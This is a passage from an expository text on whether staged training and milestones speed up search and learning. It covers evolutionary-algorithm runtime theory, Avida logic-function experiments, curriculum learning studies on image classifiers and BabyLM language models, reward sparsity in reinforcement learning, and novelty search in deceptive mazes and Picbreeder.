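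### How long a simple search takes

Mathematicians have worked out how the running time of an evolutionary algorithm depends on its scoring rule. They mostly study the simplest version, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a single string of *n* binary digits. In each round it copies the string, flips each digit of the copy with probability 1/*n* (so one digit flips on average), and replaces the original if the copy scores at least as well. The running time is the average number of strings it tests before it finds the best one.

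*On the Expected Runtime and the Success Probability of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Wegener, 2000) describes a method that turns the sum in the first example into a proof. The method sorts all strings into levels by score and finds, for each level, the smallest chance of moving up in one round. If that chance is one in fifty, the algorithm spends at most 50 rounds there on average. Adding these limits for all levels gives an upper limit on the average total time, because skipping a level can only reduce the total.

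The problem called OneMax scores a string by its number of 1s, which is the alternative fitness function that would have helped in the search for 31. If *i* digits are still wrong, flipping any one of them improves the score. The chance of flipping exactly one of them and nothing else is at least *i*/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718, so the average wait for an improvement is at most *en*/*i*. The wait is short at the start, when many flips help, and longest for the last digit. Adding the waits gives roughly *en* ln *n*, where ln is the natural logarithm.

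LeadingOnes counts only the 1s before the first 0. The string 11011 scores 2, because the last two 1s come after a 0. At any moment only one flip improves the score, so each of the *n* levels takes up to *en* rounds, and the total is at most *en*². Wegener gives a matching lower bound, so the time grows with the square of *n*.

The other two problems in the table show what happens when the score gives no guidance or bad guidance. In the needle-in-a-haystack problem, one string scores 1 and all the others score 0. In a trap function, the score rises with the number of 1s, but the best string is all 0s. The algorithm climbs to the string of all 1s and can then leave it only by flipping every digit in one round, which has a chance of one in *n*ⁿ. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) brings together the results for OneMax, needles and traps.

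| Problem | What improves the score | Running time | For 100 digits, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | Any additional 1 | about *en* ln *n* | 1,250 |
| LeadingOnes | The next 1 from the left | at most *en*² | at most 27,000 |
| Needle in a haystack | Only the solution | about 1.58 × 2ⁿ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Trap | Usually, moving away from the solution | about *n*ⁿ | 10²⁰⁰ |

LeadingOnes is a simple version of staged training, and it takes longer than OneMax, which rewards all the digits from the start. Until the next digit in the sequence is correct, progress further to the right doesn't raise the score and can be lost again. A strict order can therefore slow a search. It makes sense when a later ability depends on an earlier one, as walking through an airport depends on walking, but the digits in these strings don't depend on one another.

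The trap is an extreme example of a deceptive problem, in which candidates with better scores are more steps from the solution. Solving it takes about 10¹⁷⁰ times as long as solving the needle, so bad milestones can be far worse than none.

Jump functions model the effect of a missing milestone. The score rises with the number of 1s until the string is *k* digits short of the solution, then drops until the last digit is in place. To cross this gap, the algorithm has to flip exactly the *k* missing digits in one round, and the average time for a string of *n* digits grows as *n*ᵏ. With 100 digits, widening the gap from two digits to five multiplies the time by about a million.

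But how hard a gap is to cross depends on the search algorithm. Wegener reports that he and Thomas Jansen proved that an algorithm with a population and crossover can solve jump functions in time that grows only as *n*² log *n*, for any fixed gap width. When such a population is stuck at the edge of the gap, its strings lack 1s in different places. Crossing two of them can take the 1 from whichever parent has it, so mutation doesn't have to supply all the missing 1s at once. Instead of adding a milestone, the designer could change how the algorithm produces new candidates.

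Short gaps aren't sufficient either. Droste, Jansen and Wegener, in *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm*, proved that the algorithm can need exponential time even on a function with a single peak, where every string except the best can be improved by flipping a single bit. In Wegener's examples, the algorithm follows a path of steadily rising scores that passes through exponentially many strings. A search can therefore be slow because one step takes too long or because there are too many steps, and a designer has to avoid both.

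### The Royal Road

Choosing milestones that suit a particular search is harder than it looks. John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms, proposed that they work by finding short, useful pieces in different strings and combining them through crossover. To study this, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland designed problems with such pieces as milestones, called Royal Road functions, in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*.

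The simplest uses strings of 64 digits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of eight 1s earns 8 points, and an incomplete block earns nothing. The designers expected a genetic algorithm to find complete blocks in different strings and quickly join them. They expected hill climbers, which work on one string and change one digit at a time, to do badly, because most single changes earn nothing.

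In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest ran each method 200 times. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 tests on average. Two of the hill climbers never found the solution within the limit of 256,000 tests. A third hill climber, which flips one random digit and keeps the result unless the score falls, needed 6,179 tests, about a tenth as many as the genetic algorithm.

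The three hill climbers differ in how they treat ties. The two that failed accept a change only if the score rises, so when no single flip completes a block, they restart from a new random string. The successful one also accepts changes that leave the score the same, so it can move among strings with equal scores until it happens to complete a block.

The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of an effect called hitchhiking. When one string completes a block, it scores much better than the rest, and its copies soon fill the population. Nearly every string then has the same 0s that the first one had elsewhere, and crossing these strings can't produce the missing 1s. The search for 31 had a similar problem when it lost the only string with a 1 in the middle.

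The designers wrongly predicted which algorithm would make the best use of their milestones, but the milestones themselves were very effective. Mitchell and colleagues calculated that the successful hill climber needs about 301 tests to complete a single block. Later blocks take longer because more flips are wasted on blocks that are already complete. The total is 301 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8), or about 6,550 tests, close to the observed average. A blind search for all 64 digits at once would take about 2⁶⁴, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹, tests. If each correct digit earned a point, the same hill climber would finish in about 260 tests.

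They then calculated how fast an ideal genetic algorithm could be. It draws a completely new random string for every test, and whenever that string contains a block that its saved string lacks, it copies the block into the saved string. This takes about 700 tests, because each new string could contain any of the missing blocks. But the ideal algorithm has to know in advance what the blocks are. Mitchell and Forrest point out in *Fitness Landscapes* that anyone with that information would already have the solution, which is the same problem as in Dawkins's program.

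Mitchell and colleagues also tried a version with 128 digits and smaller rewards. A string received a small bonus for its first complete block, and another each for completing a pair of neighbouring blocks, a group of four and a group of eight. This time the genetic algorithm was much faster than the hill climber at reaching pairs and groups of four, and it reached a group of four about twice as often. Neither completed a group of eight within a million tests. These preliminary results, from 37 runs, fit the explanation that with smaller rewards, one lucky string takes over the population more slowly, so the other strings have time to find different blocks. A designer therefore has to decide which milestones to reward and how much to reward each one.

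### Easy examples first

Neural networks trained with gradients can often do without such rewards, but some problems give them almost no gradient to follow. A standard example is parity. The input is a list of *d* random numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of *k* of them. The network has to discover which *k* matter. Knowing all but one of the relevant numbers does not help predict the answer, because the last one decides its sign. No single number is correlated with the answer, so the network cannot start by picking out one that matters.

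The problem is easier with sparse inputs, in which most numbers are +1. If a list contains a single −1, the answer is −1 exactly when that number is relevant. Such examples let the network identify each relevant number separately, so the difficulties of finding them add instead of multiplying.

*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) proves this for a dataset with a small share of sparse examples among ordinary ones. A two-layer network that trains first on the sparse examples and then on the whole dataset can learn the parity in about *d* steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the examples come in random order and fewer than one in *d*⁴ is sparse, that network, like any other of similar size, needs at least about *d*² steps. This is because the few sparse examples hardly affect the average gradient when they are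 mixed with ordinary ones.

The designer can pick out easy examples of this problem by counting the −1s in each list, without knowing which positions matter. Multiplying by +1 changes nothing, so a list with few −1s is effectively a short one. But the designer has to know that the problem involves multiplication to see that this count is useful. For a task such as understanding a story, it is much less obvious what to count.

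The theorem also has narrow conditions. The number of relevant inputs stays fixed as the lists get longer, and it must be at least six for the lower limit of *d*² to hold. The network trains one layer at a time with a special measure of error. The proof that random order is slower applies to training with noise added to the gradients, because nobody has a technique for proving such limits without it. The curriculum reduces the number of training steps, but someone still has to collect an enormous dataset to get enough sparse examples, since one in *d*⁴ means one in 100 million for lists of 100 numbers.

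Abbe and colleagues found similar effects in less extreme experiments, using ordinary training, a network with four hidden layers and a parity of 5 inputs among 100. The number of training steps grew as sparse examples became rarer if the order was random, but stayed the same with the curriculum. When sparse examples were very rare, random order also needed about a million examples, which is enough to learn the task without any sparse ones, so the sparse examples were practically no help.

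The curriculum did harm when half of the examples were sparse, because the network would be trained on plenty of them anyway. It also helped less with more complicated targets. When the researchers added a second product, of six other inputs, to the target, starting with sparse examples helped the network learn the product of five but not the rest of the target.

### What the speed-up requires

Milestones can shorten a search this dramatically only under five conditions:

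1. The designer knows what the milestones are.
2. A test can detect each one reliably, with an affordable amount of computation.
3. The search keeps what it has found while it looks for the next milestone.
4. The search can cross every gap between neighbouring milestones, and there are not too many gaps.
5. The milestones lie on a path that reaches the goal.

Reliable tests matter because, as Legg warned, an unreliable score can spoil the search even on an easy problem. Doerr proved that, for OneMax and many similar functions, noise can't make the average time worse than exponential in *n*, as long as some fixed share of the rounds is noise-free. This guarantee has little practical use, since finding a needle in a haystack also takes exponential time.

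Simon's story of two watchmakers shows why keeping partial results matters. Each watch has 1,000 parts, and each time a watchmaker adds one, he has a 1% chance of being interrupted. Tempus's unfinished watches fall apart whenever he puts them down, so he completes only about 44 of every million he starts. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the group he is working on. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. This undercounts the time Hora spends on groups he finishes, and counting it in full gives a factor of about 2,000.

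Mitchell and Forrest note that selection must be strong enough to preserve useful blocks but weak enough to prevent hitchhiking. Frequent mutations keep the population varied but break up blocks it has already found. The designer has to find a balance that suits the problem.

The fifth condition is especially hard to check while a search is running. On OneMax and on a trap function, the algorithm receives the same scores all the way up to the string of all 1s. Reaching that string completes the search on OneMax, but on a trap with 100 digits the algorithm still needs about 10²⁰⁰ more tests.

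## What do controlled experiments show about training in stages?

For short binary strings, mathematicians can calculate how much time each milestone saves. For anything more complicated, researchers have to compare searches with and without milestones, keeping everything else the same. They have done this with self-copying programs, simulated predators and neural networks. In some of these experiments, milestones determined whether the search succeeded, and in others they made no measurable difference.

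### Digital organisms that learn logic

One of the clearest comparisons comes from Avida, the artificial life system that followed Tierra. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to test Darwin's idea that complex organs like the eye evolve through many simpler stages.

An Avida organism is a program made of instructions from a set of 26. The ancestor in these experiments had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. Each run started with 3,600 identical ancestors on a grid. Copying at first produced a little under one mutation for every four copies. Each newborn replaced its parent or a neighbour, so programs that copied themselves faster took over the grid.

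Executing instructions takes energy, and an organism can earn more by performing logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The hardest function, EQU (for "equals"), compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match. For 1100 and 1010, the output is 1001. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, performs any logic. It outputs 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. An organism must build every other function from nands, and the reward doubles with each additional nand a function requires.

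| Functions | Fewest nands required | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply one another, so an organism that performs all nine functions gets 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times the energy of an equally long organism that performs none. An organism earns the reward for a function only if all 32 output digits are correct. No single mutation of the ancestor produces even the easiest function, and the shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write by hand has 19 instructions.

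They then varied which functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row tended to have shorter genomes than those in the first, so they reproduced faster and tested more programs, on average 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million. Yet none of the 50 populations evolved EQU. Their true success rate could still be up to about 6%, but the difference from 46% is far too large to be luck.

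Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that can be built from simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this. The objection still matters to an engineer, though. The researchers knew that everything in this world is made of nands, and they had found by exhaustive search how many each function needs. They could set sensible rewards because they already understood the whole route to EQU.

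The middle row of the table is more encouraging than the earlier calculation with ten components, in which removing one milestone made the search about a hundred times longer. In Avida, removing one or two milestones lowered the success rate from 46% to 34%, a difference small enough that it may be chance. The researchers tried all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations each, and at least one of the ten evolved EQU in every case.

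This happened because many different routes lead to EQU. In the 23 successful populations of the first experiment, the parent of the first organism to perform EQU could perform between four and eight of the simpler functions, but no single function was present in all 23 parents. So a designer's list of milestones can be missing some if the search can reach the goal by other routes. The experiment doesn't show how many can be missing, because it had no condition between rewarding six simpler functions and rewarding none.

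### The step backwards

Because Avida records every birth, the researchers could trace a successful lineage mutation by mutation. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only births in which the offspring differed genetically from its parent. Of those steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it.

Most of the harmful steps did little damage, but step 110 destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and more than halved its fitness. Only two organisms ever had that genome. The next mutation in the line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, the organism lost that ability, so the harmful mutation had been necessary for this route.

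They checked the other successful populations in the same way. In five of the 23, the mutation just before EQU was harmful when it arose, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that mutation.

It was even more common for the mutation that produced EQU to destroy at least one simpler function, which happened in 20 of the 23 populations. The organisms were reusing instructions. In the lineage described above, EQU needed 35 of the organism's 60 instructions, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions.

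A strict sequence of tests could block progress if it required organisms to keep every ability they had acquired. Such a rule seems sensible, and Legg wanted to keep testing agents on the easy problems for a similar reason, but in Avida it would have rejected 20 of the 23 breakthroughs when they happened. Other mutations might have produced EQU later without losing an earlier ability, but the search would have had fewer routes to it.

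The Avida experiments tested whether rewarding milestones helps, but they provide little evidence about putting milestones in order, because all the rewards were available throughout and the organisms could evolve the functions in any sequence.

### Catching slower prey first

In *Incremental Evolution of Complex General Behavior* (1997), Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen tested training in stages. They evolved neural networks that steered a predator after its prey in a simulated world. The predator could sense only nearby prey, so when the prey got away, the network had to remember where it had gone.

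The researchers could make the task harder by making the prey faster or by letting it make more moves before the chase began. They evolved some populations on the hard version from the start and others in steps, beginning with easy prey. Each time the task changed, the algorithm evolved modifications to the best network so far. This restored some variety to a population whose members had become nearly identical while adapting to the previous task.

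Direct evolution tended to settle on mechanical habits, such as moving back and forth, which help a little but don't amount to hunting. Evolution in stages produced predators that caught prey more effectively and in more varied situations. A likely reason is that some networks do clearly better than others against easy prey, whereas almost every untrained network fails against fast prey with a head start, which leaves few differences for selection to act on.

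The designers also needed to know less than the designers of the Avida rewards did. They only had to make the prey slower, without working out which abilities make up hunting. Many engineering tasks can be made easier in a similar way, such as by slowing an opponent or smoothing the ground. It is much less clear what the equivalent would be for understanding a conversation.

### Starting small

Neural networks trained by gradient descent get more information from each example than a score provides, so it's less obvious that they need training in stages. The best-known early evidence that they do came from the linguist and cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman.

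Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained networks on sentences from an artificial language with some of the complications of English, such as relative clauses. In "the dogs that the girl feeds bark", for example, "bark" has to agree with "dogs", although "girl" is nearer, so a network has to keep track of the plural subject through the clause in between.

The networks failed when they had their full memory from the beginning, but succeeded when Elman severely limited their memory at first and then gradually relaxed the limit. A network that forgets everything after a few words can only learn patterns that span a few words, so the limit had the same effect as showing it simple material first. In an earlier paper, *Incremental Learning, or The Importance of Starting Small*, Elman had also got the networks to learn by presenting the input in increments. He suggested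 that the long immaturity of human children might help them learn language in a similar way.

Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, revisited the question with similar networks and found instead that starting small was unnecessary. In their simulations of languages like Elman's, holding back the complex sentences often made learning worse.

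Perhaps this is because even a complex sentence has easy parts. A network that can't yet handle the relative clause can still learn from the same sentence that a noun usually follows "the". Since it can learn something from every word, training on easy sentences first adds little and delays practice on the difficult ones.

The disagreement also exposes a general problem with such comparisons. When a network trained without stages fails, the task may require stages, or the experimenter may have chosen poor training settings.

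Yoshua Bengio, Jérôme Louradour, Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston revived the idea in 2009 in *Curriculum Learning*, which gave it the name most researchers now use. In one of their experiments, networks learned to classify drawings of shapes. Networks that trained first on regular shapes, such as squares and circles, and then on more varied ones did better than networks that trained on the varied shapes throughout. Of the many studies that followed, some found that easy examples should come first, while others found that starting with the hardest ones worked as well or better.

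### Twenty-five thousand image classifiers

In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) tested the value of curricula by training more than 25,000 networks, mainly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories.

A curriculum in these experiments has three parts. The first is a difficulty score for each picture, based on how consistently other networks get it right when it is left out of their training set. The second is a pacing function, which sets how much of the data the network may use at each point in training. It might begin with the easiest fifth, for example, and add the rest gradually. The third is the order, which was easiest first, hardest first or random. The random order serves as a control. Networks in that group also start with a small set of pictures and get more over time, so if they do as well as the easy-first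 group, any benefit can't come from the order.

Wu and colleagues tried 180 pacing functions with each of the three orders, which made 540 curricula, and ran each one three times. Many beat the average of ordinary training. But among 540 curricula, some will look good by luck, so they also trained 540 ordinary networks, divided them into 180 groups of three and took the best group average as the baseline. None of the curricula was significantly better than that baseline. The order didn't matter either, and on CIFAR-10 the best average came from a random order.

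This result casts doubt on many smaller studies. A researcher who tunes a new curriculum carefully and compares it with a single ordinary run can easily find an improvement that isn't there.

Wu and colleagues also found that networks learn the pictures in a fairly consistent order even when nobody arranges them, which helps to explain the result. They recorded when each of 142 combinations of network design and training method learned each CIFAR-10 picture for good, and similar designs learned the pictures in similar orders. A network's gradients let it fit the easy pictures first, which in effect sorts them, so a designer who arranges them from easy to hard mostly reproduces an order that would have occurred anyway.

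Curricula did help under two conditions, one of which was limited training time. With 17,600 training steps, about 50 passes through the data, they made no difference. With 1,760 steps, easy-first training was better than ordinary training, and its advantage was larger with only 352 steps, a single pass. Hardest-first training did not have this advantage.

The other condition was bad data, in which the researchers gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the CIFAR-100 pictures, so a picture of a train might be labelled "rose". This time, easy-first training was much better at every level of noise. But mislabelled pictures look very difficult, because other networks never predict their labels, and with 20% and 60% noise, training with the best pacing functions never reached them. Most of the benefit at those two levels probably came from leaving out the bad data, not from the order of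 the rest.

The researchers found the same pattern on larger collections of food photographs. They warned against applying it to very different tasks, since they had used their computing budget to test many curricula rather than many kinds of problem.

### A hundred million words

Training a large language model resembles the short-of-time condition in that the model often sees most of its text only once or a few times. Curricula might therefore be more useful for language than for photographs. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, has given many teams a reason to try them. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly as many as a person hears while growing up, or on at most 10 million in a smaller category. The organisers supply a collection that includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and Wikipedia articles in simple English.

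In the first round of the BabyLM Challenge, 13 teams (42%) used some kind of curriculum, such as ordering the training material from simple to complex. This was the most common approach. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), most of these attempts brought no consistent improvement, although one curriculum model did well.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that two rounds later, curricula were again the most popular approach, but the best entries instead changed the model's architecture or what it was trained to predict. This round also limited the total number of words a model could read, counting repetitions, to ten passes through the full allowance, which made it possible to test whether curricula save training time.

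The winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word category does use difficulty, though in an unexpected way. It trains a model to fill in hidden words, and it mostly hides the words the model currently predicts poorly. It scored 58.3, compared with 57.3 for the best of the organisers' baseline models.

The strongest baseline, GPT-BERT, which won the previous round, itself uses a mild form of staging. It trains on passages of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the first 60% of its steps, then on passages of 256 and finally 512. In the 100-million-word category, no challenge entry matched its best score on language tasks, 63.0. The organisers didn't test how much the growing passages contributed, so this is only a hint that lengthening passages during training might be useful. GPT-BERT also reduces the share of words it hides from 30% to 15%, so this part of its task starts out harder,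 while the short passages make another part easier at first.

The third round also came close to Turing's idea of educating a child machine. In a new category, a small "student" model could get feedback from a larger "teacher". In the winning entry, the student continued a story, and the teacher graded the result for coherence, readability and creativity. The entry scored 54.4 on language tasks, hardly better than the organisers' teacher-and-student baseline at 54.1, and well below GPT-BERT, which had been trained on ordinary text. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), none of the entries with a teacher outperformed the entries in the 100-million-word text category, and the organisers merged the teacher category into the text categories for the 2026 round.

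A competition is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because each team changes many things at once, and a poor model may have hidden the benefit of a good curriculum. But in dozens of attempts over several years, no team has found a simple-to-complex ordering that reliably works, which suggests that any general benefit is small.

### Sorting the training text

Several recent studies changed only the order of the text and left the model alone. They are less uniformly negative than the BabyLM results.

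*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) describes an attempt to separate the effect of a curriculum's order from the effect of which text the model reads. The two are mixed because a model that reads text sorted from easy to hard and stops early never reaches the hardest part. The researchers took three curricula whose models had performed best partway through training and then got worse. For each, they collected the text the model had read up to its best point, shuffled it and trained a new model on it. The new models did better than models trained on all the text in random order, so leaving out the hardest text helped. But the original models, which had read the same text in order, did better still.

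This is evidence that order can matter, but it is open to Wu and colleagues' objection about fair baselines. The researchers chose these three curricula and their stopping points after seeing how well the ordered models performed. They did not do the same for the shuffled models, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of order.

*Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) reports larger gains from sorting text by influence, an estimate of how much training on one example affects the model's performance on others. Most curricula instead sort by something a person would recognise as difficulty, such as sentence length or word rarity. In the best cases, ordering by influence beat random order by 12.4 percentage points for a RoBERTa model and 4.6 for a Llama model.

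The influence scores must come from a model, so nobody could have written this curriculum in advance by thinking about how children learn. The researchers suggest that it may work because of the mechanics of training rather than because it resembles a child's development. If they are right, the result supports careful ordering but gives little support to the idea that a person can plan the order in advance.

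A third study, *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), compared training text in random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty, using Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes. A statistical analysis divided each training run into phases, and the models went through the same sequence of phases in every order. The curricula changed how long a model spent in each phase and which text it saw there. This fits the finding that image classifiers learn pictures in much the same order regardless of their designers' choices.

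The order did affect training stability. In the smaller models, gradients were noisier with random order than with the curricula. The difference shrank as the models grew, so the researchers think that order matters most when a model has little capacity to spare. They also point out that sorting by difficulty partly sorts by source. If legal documents score as difficult, for example, the model trains on them late, and the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of subject.

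### When the reward almost never comes

A language model learning to predict text gets useful feedback from the first word. Suppose its vocabulary has 50,000 words and it gives each an equal chance. If the next word is "river", the gradient shows how to change every parameter to make "river" more likely in that position. The model learns from every attempt this way, even though it would guess the right word only once in 50,000 attempts.

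In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a good answer before it can get credit for one. In GRPO, one of the standard methods that Qiu and colleagues compared with their evolution strategy, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. On a difficult task, every answer may be wrong, in which case all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing. The same happens if every answer is right.

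The chance of avoiding this is easy to calculate when each answer is simply right or wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* and writes *G* independent answers, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is

1 − *p*ᴳ − (1 − *p*)ᴳ

because *p*ᴳ is the chance that all are right and (1 − *p*)ᴳ the chance that all are wrong. For groups of eight answers, this gives:

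| Chance of solving the problem | Share of groups that teach the model anything |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0008% |

The table is symmetrical, so a model that solves a problem 99% of the time also learns from only 8% of its groups. Problems of medium difficulty are the most informative, but a problem's difficulty changes as the model improves. DAPO, a method that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, therefore discards problems on which the answers are all right or all wrong and draws new ones until it has enough mixed groups. This adjusts the difficulty without anyone having to write a sequence of lessons.

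A designer can also use stages to raise a model's success rate on a hard problem, which moves the problem up the table. Suppose a problem requires ten steps in a row and a model gets each step right half the time. The model solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, so it can learn from fewer than 1% of its groups. If it first practises on single-step problems, it can learn from 99% of its groups. Once this practice has raised its accuracy to 90% per step, it solves the ten-step problem in 35% of attempts and can learn from 97% of its groups on that problem.

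This explains most of the disagreement between the experiments. The Avida populations that could earn a reward only for EQU each tested over 20 million programs without one success, so their scores contained no information about logic. Predators chasing fast prey had a similar but less extreme problem. Networks that classify photographs or predict words get a graded error on every example, so they can start anywhere, and sorting the examples changes little.

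Some results complicate the case for training in stages. In Qiu and colleagues' Countdown experiments, GRPO barely improved the smallest Qwen model, as one would expect if the model hardly ever got a useful reward. But the evolution strategy improved the same model much more, without any easier puzzles. As with Rohde and Plaut's networks, changing the training method brought a gain that a curriculum might also have brought.

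A gradient doesn't always provide a useful signal. It provided almost none in Abbe and colleagues' parity problem, which is why easy examples helped there and not with photographs. Before building a curriculum, a designer can check whether the gradient is useful with fairly little effort, by training without a curriculum for a while and seeing whether the score improves.

The ten-step calculation also depends on practice with single steps carrying over to the whole problem. In Avida, the researchers could verify this by seeing that most of the instructions behind EQU also served simpler functions. If a model instead learns a trick that works only on one-step problems, its chance of solving the ten-step problem will still be one in 1,024, as it was at the start.

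## When do milestones chosen in advance mislead a search?

Practice on a milestone wastes training time if it doesn't carry over to the goal. A badly chosen milestone can do more damage by drawing the search away from the goal or rewarding a trick instead of the ability the designer wanted.

### A maze with a dead end

Suppose a robot starts 10 metres south of a maze's exit. One corridor runs straight north but ends at a wall 2 metres short of the exit. The only route to the exit goes 10 metres south before looping round. A designer evolves a controller for the robot and scores each candidate by the robot's straight-line distance from the exit at the end of a trial.

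A robot that drives into the dead end finishes 2 metres from the exit and scores very well. One that has learned the first stretch of the real route finishes 20 metres away and scores worse than a robot that never moved. Selection discards the robot on the real route and fills the population with robots that head for the dead end.

The maze is deceptive, though less so than the trap functions. The problem in Avida was even less deceptive, but some populations still reached EQU only through a harmful mutation.

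Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare deception to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. You have to push your fingers together before you can get free, just as a search may have to move away from its goal before it can reach it. Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to know which intermediate steps to reward. Training in stages can get around a dead end, but only if the designer knows the problem well enough to see where the dead ends are. They therefore tried leaving the goal out of the score.

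### Searching for novelty

Their method, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. In the maze experiments, it worked like this:

1. NEAT, the method that evolves neural networks from small beginnings, produces networks that each steer a simulated robot. The robot can sense nearby walls and the direction of the exit.
2. The program runs each robot for a fixed time and records where it stops.
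3. It compares this position with those of other robots in the population and with an archive of earlier positions. The further away the nearest ones are, the higher the robot's score.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the position goes into the archive.
5. The networks with the highest scores produce the next candidates, and the process repeats until a robot stops at the exit.

The score of a robot *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

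*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + dist(*x*, *μ*₂) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*ₖ)]

Here *μ*₁ is the nearest recorded position, *μ*₂ the next nearest, and so on. In the maze, "dist" is the square of the ordinary distance. If a robot stops in a crowded dead end where its three nearest neighbours are each 1 unit away, it scores 1. If it stops in an empty corridor where they are each 10 units away, it scores 100. Once many robots have stopped in that corridor, a robot has to stop somewhere else to score well.

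Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with the same algorithm scoring robots by their closeness to a maze's exit, and with random selection. They ran each method 40 times in a medium maze and 40 times in a harder one, where robots had to pass through much lower-scoring areas.

| Maze | Solved when rewarding closeness | Solved when rewarding novelty | Solved with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
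| Medium | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 3 | 39 | 4 |

In the medium maze, rewarding closeness worked but took about three times as many tests on average (56,334 compared with 18,274). In the hard maze, it did no better than choosing parents at random.

The researchers had designed these mazes to be deceptive, so the size of novelty search's advantage is weak evidence about ordinary problems. But they also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, a standard test not designed to favour novelty search, and the novelty-driven controllers walked significantly further than those selected for distance. A likely reason is that the early controllers all fall over. Rewarding distance favours whichever one falls furthest forward, which may be a poor start for learning to walk. Novelty search soon runs out of new ways to fall, so it begins to favour controllers that do something else.

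### Pictures nobody was looking for

Stanley's interest in searching without a goal came from Picbreeder, a website he and his students built for breeding pictures. A user saw 15 images and picked one or more that looked interesting, and the program produced 15 variations on them. Users could publish their images for others to continue breeding. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years the site had almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users.

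A small neural network draws each image by calculating the brightness of every point from its coordinates. The NEAT algorithm mutates these networks.

Users found butterflies, apples, planets and faces this way, usually by accident. According to Quanta Magazine, Stanley was breeding an alien face when its round eyes drifted downwards and began to look like wheels, so he turned it into a racing car. He traced the ancestry of other images and found that nearly all had come from something that looked completely different. The best-known one, a skull, took 74 generations and had ancestors that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

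In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) then tried to evolve six of these images on purpose. They used the same algorithm and kind of network, but replaced the users with a score for how closely a candidate matched the target. Each run had a population of 150 and could last 30,000 generations, for a total of up to 4.5 million images. The users who found the skull had seen about 1,100 images along the way, at 15 per generation.

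| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Connections in the original | Average connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | – |

Woolley and Stanley argue that comparing the images more strictly would have made the program's results worse. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so the more accurately a score measures resemblance to the eye, the lower they score.

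However, the experiment doesn't show that searching without a goal is a good way to reach a particular goal. Picbreeder's users found a skull without being asked for one, and Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that re-evolving it from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a person. The site succeeded at the much easier task of finding something interesting, and it had people to judge what was interesting. General intelligence is a more specific goal than finding something interesting, but probably a less specific one than reproducing a given picture of a skull, since many different designs might be intelligent.

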